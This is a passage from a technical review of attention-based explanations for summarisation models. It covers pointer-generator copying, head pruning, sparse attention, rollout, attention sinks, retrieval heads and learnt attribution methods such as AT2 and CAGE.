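Suppose someone moves an amount $m$ of attention from a copied word $w$ to a different word, while the generation probability and the vocabulary distribution stay fixed. The copying term then gives

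$$\Delta P(w) = -(1 - p_{\text{gen}})\, m$$

See and colleagues measured a mean $p_{\text{gen}}$ of 0.17 on test articles. At that value, moving 0.7 of the attention from one source word to another lowers the first word's probability by $0.83 \times 0.7 = 0.58$ and raises the second's by the same amount. If "2-0" is outside the vocabulary and has a weight of 0.9, its probability falls from 0.75 to 0.17. If the attention moves to "Saturday", that word will very likely appear in the summary where the score should be.

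Under the same assumptions, the total variation distance between the two outputs is $(1 - p_{\text{gen}})\,m$. To stay within Jain and Wallace's tolerance $\epsilon$, the most attention anyone can move between different words is

$$m \le \frac{\epsilon}{1 - p_{\text{gen}}}$$

For their tolerances of 0.01 and 0.05, this comes to 0.012 and 0.06. But in the film review, nearly all the attention could move from "waste" to "was".

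New weights change the context vector, which feeds into both the switch and the vocabulary distribution, so the assumption that the rest stays fixed is not quite right. If a word in the vocabulary loses attention, the generator might compensate by giving it a higher probability. It can't do this for a word outside the vocabulary, whose probability is $(1 - p_{\text{gen}})A(w)$ and so can't exceed the attention on it. For example, if the weight on "2-0" falls to 0.2, its probability can be at most 0.2, whatever the value of the switch.

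The result also depends on how much the model copies. In Wilber and colleagues' XSum model, the switch gives an average weight of 0.828 to generating words and 0.172 to copying them, so moving 0.7 of the attention away from a copied word would lower its probability by only about 0.12. Most words in that model's summaries are generated from its vocabulary, as words in a translation are.

Repeated words are an exception. If "Argentina" occurs in two sentences, with weights of 0.6 and 0.1, exchanging the weights moves the highlight from one sentence to the other but leaves the sum of the weights at 0.7 and the copying term unchanged. The context vector changes a little because the two encoder states differ, and coverage also changes, which may affect later words. The original highlight correctly shows which occurrence contributed more to the copying term, but it can't show whether the model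 would have done as well with the other.

In See and colleagues' summary about Andy Murray, the probability of copying "before" would be the same whether all the attention was on that word in one source sentence, all on it in the other, or split between them. This matters when the two sentences report different things.

### A tolerance for summarisers

Requiring the whole output distribution to stay the same is stricter than necessary for a summariser, because most of its 50,000 words have no chance of appearing. Baan and colleagues therefore proposed a criterion based on beam search, the usual way of choosing the words. At each step, beam search extends the partial summaries it has kept and keeps the $K$ most probable results. See and colleagues used a $K$ of 4. Under the proposed criterion, a swap counts as equivalent if the probabilities of the top $K$ words at each step change by no more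 than a small tolerance $\epsilon$. An experimenter would search for one set of adversarial weights per step, then combine the results to see how far the attention for a whole summary could change.

Baan and colleagues write that this will leave the output sequence identical, but small differences can add up. If a word's probability falls from 0.50 to 0.49, its log-probability falls by 0.02. The same fall at every step of a 56-word summary lowers the total log-probability by 1.13, enough to erase the lead of a summary that had been three times as probable as another candidate. A word from outside the top $K$ could also enter it. A safer version would rerun the search with the new weights and compare the finished summaries.

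They left the experiment for future work and also suggested a more specific one, which would make an attention head that focuses on locations attend only to people, then check whether places in the summary become people. Later that year, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*, still called adversarial attention a promising next step that nobody had applied to sequence-to-sequence tasks, although Moradi and colleagues had just applied it to translation. The translation test is cruder than the proposed one because it checks only whether the most probable word stays the same. It would miss a swap that lowers the probability of "beat" from 0.9 to 0.4 but leaves it the most probable word.

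## Transformer summarisers: many attention maps for one word

See and colleagues' network computes one set of attention weights for each summary word, so a display has only one map of the source to shade. A transformer computes a separate map in every head of every layer. In the summariser that Baan and colleagues examined in 2019, the encoder and decoder each have four layers of eight heads, so the decoder produces 32 maps of the source for each summary word. The model processes the first 400 words of an article, so there are nearly 13,000 weights for a single summary word. Two people who select the same word can therefore see different parts of the article shaded if their displays are set to show different maps.

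### Self-attention and cross-attention

A head attends by matching vectors. It multiplies the vector it is updating by a trained matrix to get a query, $q$. It multiplies each vector it may attend to by two more matrices to get a key, $k_i$, and a value, $v_i$. The weights depend on how well the query matches each key, and the head outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q^\top k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_i a_i v_i$$

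Here $d_k$ is the number of dimensions in a key. Every head has its own matrices, so one head may match each word with its neighbour while another picks out place names. The layer combines the outputs of its heads and adds the result to its input vector. This addition, called a residual connection, lets a position keep its old content even when its heads attend to other positions.

In self-attention, the queries and keys come from the same text. Source words attend to one another in the encoder, and summary words attend to earlier summary words in the decoder. In cross-attention, the query comes from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's final states. Only cross-attention gives each summary word its own map of the source. The encoder finishes its self-attention before the decoder writes anything, which is why the shading in Passali and colleagues' financial news display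 doesn't change with the summary. The decoder's self-attention adds 32 more maps in Baan and colleagues' model, but these cover the summary so far, so they aren't used to shade the source.

The model can also copy words from the source, as the pointer-generator does. One cross-attention head in the top decoder layer, the copy head, supplies the copying probabilities. The other 31 cross-attention heads affect the word only through the vectors they pass on.

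### What single heads attend to

Baan and colleagues first looked at heatmaps. One decoder head seemed to focus on locations in an article about the Iranian nuclear programme, and others seemed to focus on people, organisations or days of the week. But a head that had seemed to focus on names did not do so in a story about a craze for butter cookies in Hong Kong. To find out which patterns held in general, they measured three things over 1,000 articles.

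For parts of speech, they used the KL divergence to compare the mix of nouns, verbs and so on in the article with the mix that the head attended to. The divergence is 0 when the two mixes are identical. If nouns make up 30% of an article and a head gives them 60% of its weight, it is about 0.2. In Baan and colleagues' later paper, even the most specialised heads scored below 0.5. For named entities, they added up the attention on names. About 10% of the words in an article belong to names, and some heads gave them about 30% of their weight, which left most of it on other words.

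The clearest pattern was positional. Six heads put their largest weight on the word before or after the current one at least 80% of the time. At least five decoder heads mostly attended to the word being written or one of its neighbours. Such heads are easy to describe, but a reader can learn little from a map of neighbouring words about why the model chose its content.

Baan and colleagues also trained the same model again from different random starting values. The second model had a similar number of position heads but no location head, and two of its heads favoured verbs in a way that none did in the first. A label such as "the location head" therefore describes one training run. The researchers ask whether this counts against using attention for transparency or in favour of it, since attention might reveal real differences between models. The two models did differ on individual articles,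 where their scores were eight ROUGE points apart on average, even though their average ROUGE-1 scores were almost equal, at 38.76 and 38.81.

### Removing heads

To test whether the heads mattered, Baan and colleagues switched them off one at a time and had the model write 1,000 summaries. Only switching off the copy head changed the ROUGE-1 score significantly. They took this as a strong sign that people should be careful when using attention to make summarisation transparent.

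The caution is reasonable, but an unchanged average doesn't show that the summaries stayed the same. The comparison of the two training runs shows how much an average can hide. Removing a head could likewise improve some summaries and damage others, or change a few important words without moving the score much. If removing the location head made the model name the wrong city once in every ten 56-word summaries, ROUGE-1 would fall by only about 0.2 points, which a test on 1,000 summaries could easily miss.

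Heads can also be redundant. If two heads both pass on the score "2-0", removing only one may change nothing, just as deleting one of two sentences about Germany's win might. A better test would keep the summary fixed, switch off heads one at a time and in groups, and record how much the log-probability of each summary word drops.

Baan and colleagues' pruning experiment supports the idea of redundancy. They used a method from *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), which multiplies each head's output by a trainable gate between 0 and 1 and adds a penalty to the training loss for every gate that stays open:

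$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t^*) + \lambda L_C$$

The first term is the usual summarisation loss, $L_C$ approximates the number of open gates, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model lost 34 of its 64 encoder self-attention and decoder cross-attention heads, but its ROUGE-1 score fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. The lost heads included the location head but none of the position heads. Baan and colleagues then switched off the remaining heads one at a time, and for six heads this caused a significant drop. This suggests that some heads had looked unnecessary only because others could do the same work.

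However, pruning heads and switching them off test different things. During pruning, the network retrains as it loses heads, so the remaining heads can learn new functions. Pruning therefore shows that the task can be done with fewer heads, but not that the original network did not use the removed ones.

Translation results suggest that cross-attention is a better basis for a display than self-attention, because models need more of their cross-attention heads. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* reports that one translation model lost only 0.25 BLEU points when 44 of its 48 encoder heads were pruned. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), a translation model still produced reasonable output with only 20% of its encoder or decoder self-attention heads, but pruning more than 60% of its cross-attention heads was catastrophic. Baan and colleagues removed 14 of 32 cross-attention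 heads, or 44%, which may have been too few to cause such damage.

Cao and Wang (2021), in *Attention Head Masking for Inference Time Content Selection in Abstractive Summarization*, provide more direct evidence that cross-attention affects a summary's content. For each article, they marked the source words that matched the human-written summary. While a trained BART summariser generated its own summary, they restricted its heads to the marked words by setting the attention score of every other word to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of 0. They compared the ROUGE score with the score when the same head attended equally to every word.

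The gains were largest in the top layers. On CNN/Daily Mail, restricting 15 of the 16 heads in the top layer gave the best result. The gain from restricting a whole layer differed from the sum of the gains from its separate heads, so the heads don't select content independently. These tests used the human-written summary to identify the important words, but a new article has no such summary, so Cao and Wang also trained a separate network to mark them. With its marks, BART's ROUGE-1 score on CNN/Daily Mail rose from 44.19 to 45.54. On XSum, the score for word pairs (ROUGE-2) rose only from 22.30 to 22.31.

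Cross-attention can therefore steer what a summariser includes, even if Baan and colleagues' summariser could do without nearly any one head. But this evidence comes from imposing weights on groups of heads, so it doesn't establish that any one head's own weights explain a particular word.

Cao and Wang also looked at which source word received each head's largest weight. In the top layers, this tended to be the word BART was about to write, while in the lower layers it tended to be an important word that BART wasn't using at that step, and often the first word of the article. Maps from the top layers are therefore better for finding the source of a copied word. A map from a lower layer may highlight the article's main points whichever summary word the reader selects.

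### Sparser attention

Softmax gives every word some weight, which blurs the maps. Baan and colleagues tried replacing it with sparsemax, which finds the set of weights closest to the scores $z$:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z) = \underset{p}{\arg\min}\, \lVert p - z \rVert^2$$

The weights $p$ still have to sum to 1, but they can be exactly 0. For scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of about 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. With sparsemax throughout the encoder, 97% of the encoder's attention weights became zero and ROUGE-1 stayed at 38.73. Using sparsemax in the copy head cut the ROUGE score by roughly half, so the decoder's whole top layer kept softmax.

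The sparse model looked more transparent because its heads were more specialised and more of them mattered when switched off. Baan and colleagues therefore expected to prune fewer heads, but they could prune more.

| | Ordinary attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads whose removal changed ROUGE significantly | Only the copy head | Nine |
| Heads pruned, out of 64 | 34 | 43 |
| ROUGE-1 before pruning | 38.76 | 38.51 |
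| ROUGE-1 after pruning | 38.67 | 38.45 |

Most of the heads that had specialised in names or parts of speech disappeared. One of the few remaining encoder heads attended almost exclusively to the word "the". Baan and colleagues ask whether sparsity really improves transparency, and leave the question open.

The two results are compatible if the tests measure different things. Switching off a head shows how much the already trained network relies on it, and in the sparse network fewer heads may have had another that could take their place. Pruning shows what the network can learn to do without. Neither test measures whether a sharper map is more faithful for a given word. Moradi and colleagues' translation experiment gives a reason to doubt that it is, because sharper attention did not make the output depend more on the weights.

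### Averaging the maps

Most tools average the heads instead of choosing one. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, tested how well this works for models that transcribe or translate speech. As a reference, they masked random parts of a recording 20,000 times and measured how much each output word's probability distribution changed. They then correlated this reference with the cross-attention weights.

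In the English transcription model, the attention maps of the eight heads in the top layer correlated with the reference at 0.32 to 0.52. Averaging the eight maps raised the correlation to 0.588, higher than that of any single head. Presumably each head captures part of the relevant input along with its own noise, and averaging cancels some of the noise. Averaging across all six layers gave a slightly lower correlation, 0.577, because the lowest layers had almost no relation to the reference (0.11 for the first).

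Papi and colleagues also masked the encoder states instead of the recording. The correlation for the all-layer average rose to 0.752, so the mixing that happens in the encoder explains only part of the shortfall. They say cross-attention captures about half of the input's relevance, but this treats a correlation as a percentage. The usual measure of shared variation is the squared correlation, which is only about 35% even for the best result on the recording, 0.588. Attention is much faster to compute, though. For this model, the reference maps took about 27 hours on one graphics processor, while transcribing the test set and extracting the attention took two and a half minutes.

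Averaging the heads can also hide the one that matters most. Suppose the copy head in Baan and colleagues' model gives "2-0" a weight of 0.9 when the model copies it, while the other 31 heads each give 0.01 to "2-0" and 0.1 to the final full stop. The average weight is then about 0.04 for "2-0" and 0.10 for the full stop, so the display shades the full stop darker than the word the model copied. A tool for this kind of model should show the copy head separately.

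On text, averaged attention did badly when Suhara and Alikaniotis compared it with human annotations. In deletion tests by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, how well it did depended on the language model.

### Rollout and flow

Averaging cross-attention still gives weights for encoder states, which already contain information from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways of tracing attention back through the layers to the words themselves. Both begin by averaging the heads in each layer into one table of weights, $W$, and allowing for the residual connection:

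$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents the residual connection, through which each position keeps its own vector. Giving $I$ half the weight assumes that the residual connection and the attention matter equally.

Attention rollout then treats each weight as the proportion of information that passes along a link. It multiplies the weights along every path from a vector back to an input word and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the tables layer by layer:

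$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\,\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$$

A text of two words, "victorious" and "Saturday", is enough to show how this works. The weights are invented.

| Vector being updated | Raw weight on "victorious" | Raw weight on "Saturday" | Adjusted weight on "victorious" | Adjusted weight on "Saturday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "victorious", layer 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| "Saturday", layer 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
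| "Saturday", layer 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

A display of the raw weights in layer 2 would make "Saturday" darker than "victorious". But the vector at "Saturday" took in a lot of information from "victorious" in layer 1. Information from "victorious" can therefore reach the top through either position, so the rollout score for "victorious" is $0.8 \times 0.45 + 0.2 \times 1.0 = 0.56$. The score for "Saturday" is $0.8 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0 = 0.44$, so rollout ranks "victorious" higher.

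Attention flow treats the weights as pipe capacities. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and an algorithm finds the greatest total flow from the top vector to each word. In the example, "victorious" gets $0.45 + 0.2 = 0.65$ and "Saturday" gets 0.55. These scores don't sum to 1, because the algorithm computes the flow to each word separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small transformer that predicts, from a sentence opening such as "the key to the cabinets", whether the next verb is singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an unknown-word marker, measured how much the prediction changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and each map.

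| Map | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

At the top layer, tracing the weights back clearly helps. The table also shows that raw attention in the first layer, where the vectors are still unmixed, does about as well as the best rollout map. The advantage of tracing almost vanished on another model, DistilBERT trained to classify film reviews, where the top-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

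Both methods have drawbacks for summarisers. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that the computation needed for flow grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so an article twice as long needs 16 times as much. They tested only encoders, and warn that in a decoder, where each word can attend only to earlier ones, both methods favour the beginning of the text unless someone corrects for it.

Rollout is also limited because it uses only attention weights, which are the same whichever word the model goes on to choose. Its map for "beat" would be identical to its map for "lost" at the same step. *AtMan* (2023) makes the general point that rollout disregards the output distribution, and reports that rollout performed poorly when adapted to a model that generates text. On a question-answering collection, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, against 73.7 for the paper's own method, which manipulates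 attention and measures the effect on the output.

Newer tests of rollout on models that process both pictures and text give conflicting results. In *GLIMPSE* (2025), deleting the picture regions that rollout ranked highest reduced the model's confidence less than deleting those that raw attention ranked highest. In *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), rollout came between third and sixth of eight methods on one benchmark, depending on the measure. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats the scores only as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's internal vectors change.

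### Contributions in place of weights

ALTI+, a method from Ferrando and colleagues, keeps rollout's multiplication but replaces the attention weights. Like a measurement of vector length, it considers what each input adds to a layer's output, but it also takes direction into account. Suppose a layer's output vector $\tilde{x}_i$ is the sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one for each input. ALTI+ measures how far each of these is from the whole, adding up the absolute differences in every dimension, and converts the distances into shares:

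$$d_{i,j} = \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j) \rVert_1, \qquad c_{i,j} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,j})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i \rVert_1 - d_{i,k})}$$

For example, let the output be (4, 2), the sum of (3, 1), (2, 1) and (−1, 0). The output has size 6, and the three inputs are at distances 2, 3 and 7 from it. The first two inputs get shares of 4/7 and 3/7. The third has nonzero length but gets no share because it points away from the output.

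ALTI+ also measures the residual connection's share instead of fixing it at one half. In the decoder, that connection carries information from the words already written. ALTI+ traces this information and the information from the source through all the layers. For each output word, it then calculates the shares that came from each source word and each earlier output word, a division that an attention display can't show.

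Ferrando and colleagues checked the method on translation. In the fifth of six decoder layers, the contributions it computed had an alignment error rate of 38.8, lower than that of attention weights or vector lengths, though this mainly tests plausibility.

Ferrando and colleagues' experiment with hallucinations is more informative. They inserted an unknown-word marker at the start of the translation and selected the cases where the output then lost nearly all connection with the source. ALTI+ showed the source's relative contribution dropping in those cases, as it should. It also showed output words depending sensibly on earlier ones, such as "Williams" on "Mr." and "for" on "thanks". A similar display for a summariser might show that "Khan" came mostly from "Sadiq". The researchers say the method extends to any encoder–decoder transformer, but they tested it only on translation and ran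 no deletion test.

They also note that ALTI+, like rollout, stops at the decoder's last vector, before the softmax over the vocabulary. Unlike gradients and deletion tests, it therefore can't explain why the model gave one word a higher probability than another.

### Models with similar maps

How the maps are combined also matters in newer language models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) compared three ways of turning attention into sentence scores: the mean over heads and layers, the maximum, and rollout. The mean and the maximum were fairly similar, with a squared correlation ($r^2$) of 0.67 to 0.96. Rollout had an $r^2$ of at most 0.054 with either, so "the attention map" of such a model can refer to two nearly unrelated rankings of the same text.

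They mainly asked whether people can explain a closed model, available only through a company's interface, by examining an open one. They gave eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families passages with true-or-false questions, deleted one sentence at a time, and recorded the change in the log-odds of "true" against "false". The table gives the median $r^2$ between pairs of open models.

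| Signal in one model | Signal in the other model | Median $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | Mean attention | 0.904 |
| Rollout | Rollout | 0.861 |
| Deletion effect | Deletion effect | 0.399 |
| Mean attention | Deletion effect | 0.005 |
| Rollout | Deletion effect | 0.003 |

The models attended to much the same sentences but depended on different ones. They agreed even less about the effect of deleting single words, with a median $r^2$ of 0.168 across all eleven models. Attention maps from several summarisers that highlight the same sentence are therefore poor evidence that all the models used it.

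The near-zero values in the last two rows probably make attention look worse than it is. Deletion effects are negative for sentences that support "false", but attention weights are never negative, so attention could find all the influential sentences and still have a low correlation with the signed effects. Each sentence's score is also the sum of the attention on its words, so long sentences tend to score high in every model, which may explain some of the agreement between models. Chlenski and colleagues tested only tasks with a fixed set of answers and describe open-ended text as a next step.

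An open model can still be a useful guide in easy cases. For about a third of the questions, Qwen 2.5-14B's deletion scores showed that one sentence strongly supported its answer. In those cases, its top-ranked sentence was also the most influential one for GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of overlapping words. For the other questions, Qwen's top sentence matched GPT-4o's 47% of the time. These rankings came from deleting sentences, not from attention. The researchers could check them because GPT-4o's interface provided log-probabilities, but they had to leave out the Claude and GPT-5 families, whose interfaces did not.

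## Language models that summarise a text in their prompt

The language models that write summaries in 2026 have no separate encoder for the source. A user puts an article into a prompt with an instruction such as "Summarise this in one sentence", and the model continues the text token by token. The instruction, the source and the summary form one sequence, and the model has only self-attention over that sequence. Causal masking lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions.

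The vector at a source word therefore holds different information from an encoder state. In See and colleagues' network, the state at "victorious" could contain information from words on both sides. In a language model, the vector there can contain information from "Germany emerge" but not from "2-0 win", which comes later. It can contain information from the instruction only if the instruction comes before the article. Moving the instruction from the end of the prompt to the beginning can change every source vector, and the attention weights with them, even though the article stays the same.

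The attention weights at each step still sum to 1, but now over the whole sequence, which includes the instruction, the article, the summary so far and any markers that the software adds. A display that shades only the article shows only part of the total weight, and if it rescales that part to full strength, readers can't tell how small it was.

### The map for a word belongs to the position before it

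Suppose the model has written "Germany" and is about to write "beat". It computes the probabilities for the next token from the vector at the last position, that of "Germany". The attention weights that brought source information into that vector are the ones computed at "Germany". The weights computed at "beat" come one step later and help to predict "Argentina".

Software usually stores attention as a table with one row per token, and each row holds the attention used to predict the next token. A tool that looks up the row labelled "beat" therefore highlights the source words for whatever follows "beat". The result may still look sensible, because neighbouring summary words often draw on the same source sentence. The map for the first summary word is in the row for the last prompt token, which may be a line break or a marker that opens the model's reply. If the model splits a word into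 two tokens, the word has two maps, one from the row before it and one from the row for its own first token.

### Weight on the first token

In many language models, the first token only marks the beginning of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured how much attention this token receives in three sizes of Llama 3.1, an older open model. They counted the attention heads whose average weight on it was above 0.8.

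| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

A position that draws this much attention whatever its content is called an attention sink. Barbero and colleagues also write that in the largest model, almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the marker. The table supports a slightly weaker claim, since 78% of heads give the marker a weight above 0.8, which guarantees it only about 63% of the total attention. By either figure, the words of the article, the instruction and the summary so far share the rest. In that model, a source of 1,000 tokens gets about 16 million weights for each summary token, and most of them must be tiny.

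Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from mixing its vectors too much. Each layer of attention averages vectors, and after dozens of layers the vectors at different positions could become hard to tell apart. The marker's value vector is very short, like that of BERT's separator, so attention weight on it leaves the other vectors almost unchanged. In one test, they changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and the other vectors changed much less with the marker than without it.

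Removing the marker is a harsh test, though. When they removed it from small models trained with it always at the start, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56, so the models could barely predict text. Better support comes from small models that they trained on sequences of different lengths. Those trained on the shortest sequences, 128 tokens, had almost no sinks, and sinks became more common as the sequences grew. Other models trained without a fixed marker formed a sink on whatever token came first. If a prompt to such a model began directly with the article, the article's first word might be highlighted for every word of the summary.

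One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker the shortest, so the head changes a vector strongly after an apostrophe and hardly at all otherwise. Few heads have such a clear explanation. This one is easier to explain because it is in the first layer, where each vector still represents its own token. A head near the top that attended to "victorious" just before the model wrote "beat" would be comparing vectors that dozens of layers had already mixed.

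A display could simply leave out the first token, but rescaling the rest would then cause a new problem. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives why. If $a_0$ is the weight on the sink and the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is

$$\sum_{j \ge 0} a_j v_j \;\approx\; (1 - a_0) \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{a_j}{1 - a_0}\, v_j$$

The fractions on the right are the rescaled weights, and the factor $1 - a_0$ scales the whole head's contribution. Suppose one head gives the marker 0.98 and "victorious" 0.015, while another gives them 0.10 and 0.675. After rescaling, both heads show a weight of 0.75 on "victorious". But the factor is 0.02 for the first head and 0.90 for the second, so the second contributes 45 times as much if the value vectors are equally long. A display should therefore drop the sink and show the remaining weights without rescaling them.

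The sink may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites a recent analysis of models that process pictures and text, which argues that the sink encodes global information that shapes the output. The sink is also hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model that was given a separate, trainable sink, yet the first token still drew substantial attention in several heads.

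Sinks can also distort averages in studies that aren't trying to measure sinks. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, measured how attention falls with distance in several small models. It fell smoothly up to a distance of 95 tokens, but at 100 tokens it jumped to 3.7 times its value at 5 tokens in one Llama model. The token 100 places back was the first token of the sequence, so they excluded that distance.

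### Heads that copy

Among thousands of heads, a few seem to copy words from the prompt, as the pointer did in See and colleagues' network. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) calls them retrieval heads. To find them, researchers hide a short answer, the "needle", among unrelated passages and ask the model a question about it. According to *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026), a later paper on improving such heads, a head counts as retrieving a token at a given step if the model writes that token and the head's largest weight is on the same token inside the needle. The head's score measures how much of the needle it retrieves this way. A head that retrieved eight words of a ten-word needle would have covered 80% of it.

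This resembles what Xu and colleagues saw in BART, where attention concentrated on the next word to be copied whenever the prediction was confident. Attention from retrieval heads is also a much better basis for highlighting than an average over all heads, at least for copied words. But the criterion requires an exact match, so a head that reliably attended to "victorious" just before the model wrote "beat" would score zero for it. The needle test also has only one right answer, in one place, whereas a summariser has to choose what to copy. A retrieval head might copy the chosen text without influencing that choice.

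If retrieval heads do the copying, a model should lose facts when they stop working. The 2024 paper argues that certain methods for compressing a long context make models less factual because they remove the retrieval heads. This explanation is reasonable, but compression also removes other things, so it is weaker evidence than switching off the heads alone.

The paper also reports that models derived from the same base model use the same retrieval heads, even after further training on longer texts or fine-tuning for chat. Baan and colleagues' location head did not reappear when they retrained their summariser, but a derived model starts from its parent's trained weights rather than random ones. A developer who has identified the useful heads in a base model can probably reuse the list for models derived from it, but not for an unrelated model of the same design.

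### A learnt weight for each head

Averaging over heads gives a retrieval head and an idle head the same say. The method AT2, which *Learning to Attribute with Attention* introduces, gives each head its own coefficient instead. For a piece of source $s_i$, the score is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, \bar{a}_{\ell h}(s_i)$$

where $\bar{a}_{\ell h}(s_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the piece, averaged over the tokens of the summary sentence, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the coefficient of that head. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

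The coefficients come from deletion tests. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers hid a random half or so of the source tokens, repeated this 32 times, and recorded the probability of the original response each time. They hid a token by blocking attention to it in every head and layer, so its information couldn't reach the output through its neighbours. They fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining tokens correlated as closely as possible with the log-odds of the response. Training uses deletion, as ContextCite does, but only once per model. For a new summary, the method needs only the attention weights.

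The main test of AT2 covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini on CNN/Daily Mail and three question-answering collections. It used the two measures from the ContextCite study, the top-$k$ log-probability drop (with $k = 5$) and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients throughout. It performed about as well as fitting a separate formula to each example using many deletions, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did badly. The published results are averages over the four collections, so the advantage on summaries alone could be larger or smaller.

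An example from the question-answering data shows how averaging attention across heads can fail. A report on an American football match mentions field goals of 27, 21 and 25 yards by Neil Rackers, and the model correctly answers that his shortest was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to all three distances, but two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report, and the average gives its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token. AT2 and a fit with 256 deletions both pick out the words about the field goals.

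Once AT2 is trained, scoring takes less than half as long as one run of the model, even if the program has to recompute the attention weights. Methods that delete text for each example need at least 32 runs for similar quality. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs, so it needs less computation overall than those methods after roughly 2,000 summaries. Coefficients trained on a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those trained on the task itself, and coefficients learnt for single tokens also worked for whole sentences.

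This is probably the best case for basing highlights on attention in current models, and it no longer requires the raw weights to be faithful. They only need to contain enough information for a formula to predict the effects of deletions, which the researchers test directly. A large coefficient doesn't show that a head caused the output, because a head can attend to the right words without passing on anything the model uses. AT2 also uses the same coefficients for every word, so if one head is informative about names and another about verbs, the coefficients have to be a compromise between the two.

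### Influence through the summary so far

A language model attends to its own earlier words in the same way as to the source, and those words can carry information from the source. Direct attribution to the source can therefore miss where a statement came from. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, a model writes "He was born in 1990" and then "He is 34 years old"; the age may come from the model's earlier sentence rather than directly from the source.

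Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, trace these indirect routes. Their method, CAGE, starts from any attribution method that scores all the earlier text for each new piece of output. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1, which gives a table $A$ of direct influence. It then adds up the influence along every path from the output back to the prompt:

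$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

The first term represents direct influence, the second represents influence through one intermediate step, and so on. The sum is finite because influence only runs forward in time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the summary's sentence about age draws 0.2 of its influence from the source sentence with the birth year, 0.1 from another source sentence and 0.7 from the summary's earlier sentence "He was born in 1990". Suppose that earlier sentence draws 0.9 of its influence from the source sentence with the birth year and 0.1 from the other source sentence. The total influence on the sentence about age is then $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.83$ from the source sentence with the birth year and $0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.17$ from the other, a ratio of nearly five to one. Counting only direct influence would give a ratio of two to one.

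Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with direct attribution on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models, using five base methods. They deleted prompt sentences in order of their scores and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. A smaller area under the resulting curve means the scores ranked the important sentences higher. CAGE did better in every comparison, with an average improvement of 16% on maths problems and 11% on two other tasks with the 8B models. The gains depended heavily on the base method, since tracing paths can't correct poor direct scores. For question answering with Qwen 3 8B, CAGE reduced the area from 0.305 to 0.230 with deletion as the base method, but only from 0.383 to 0.369 with attention multiplied by integrated gradients.

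None of Walker and Ewetz's tasks was summarisation. The closest gave a model nine facts and asked it to list three. In a smaller example of this task, CAGE credited the source sentence behind the first listed fact when explaining the second and third. Walker and Ewetz interpret this as the model keeping track of what it has already used so as not to repeat it. If a summariser does the same, a source sentence could be shaded dark because the model was avoiding it, and a reader would almost certainly think the model was drawing on it. CAGE can't distinguish these cases because it discards negative scores. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping negative scores made the totals unstable. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct account of the model's computation.

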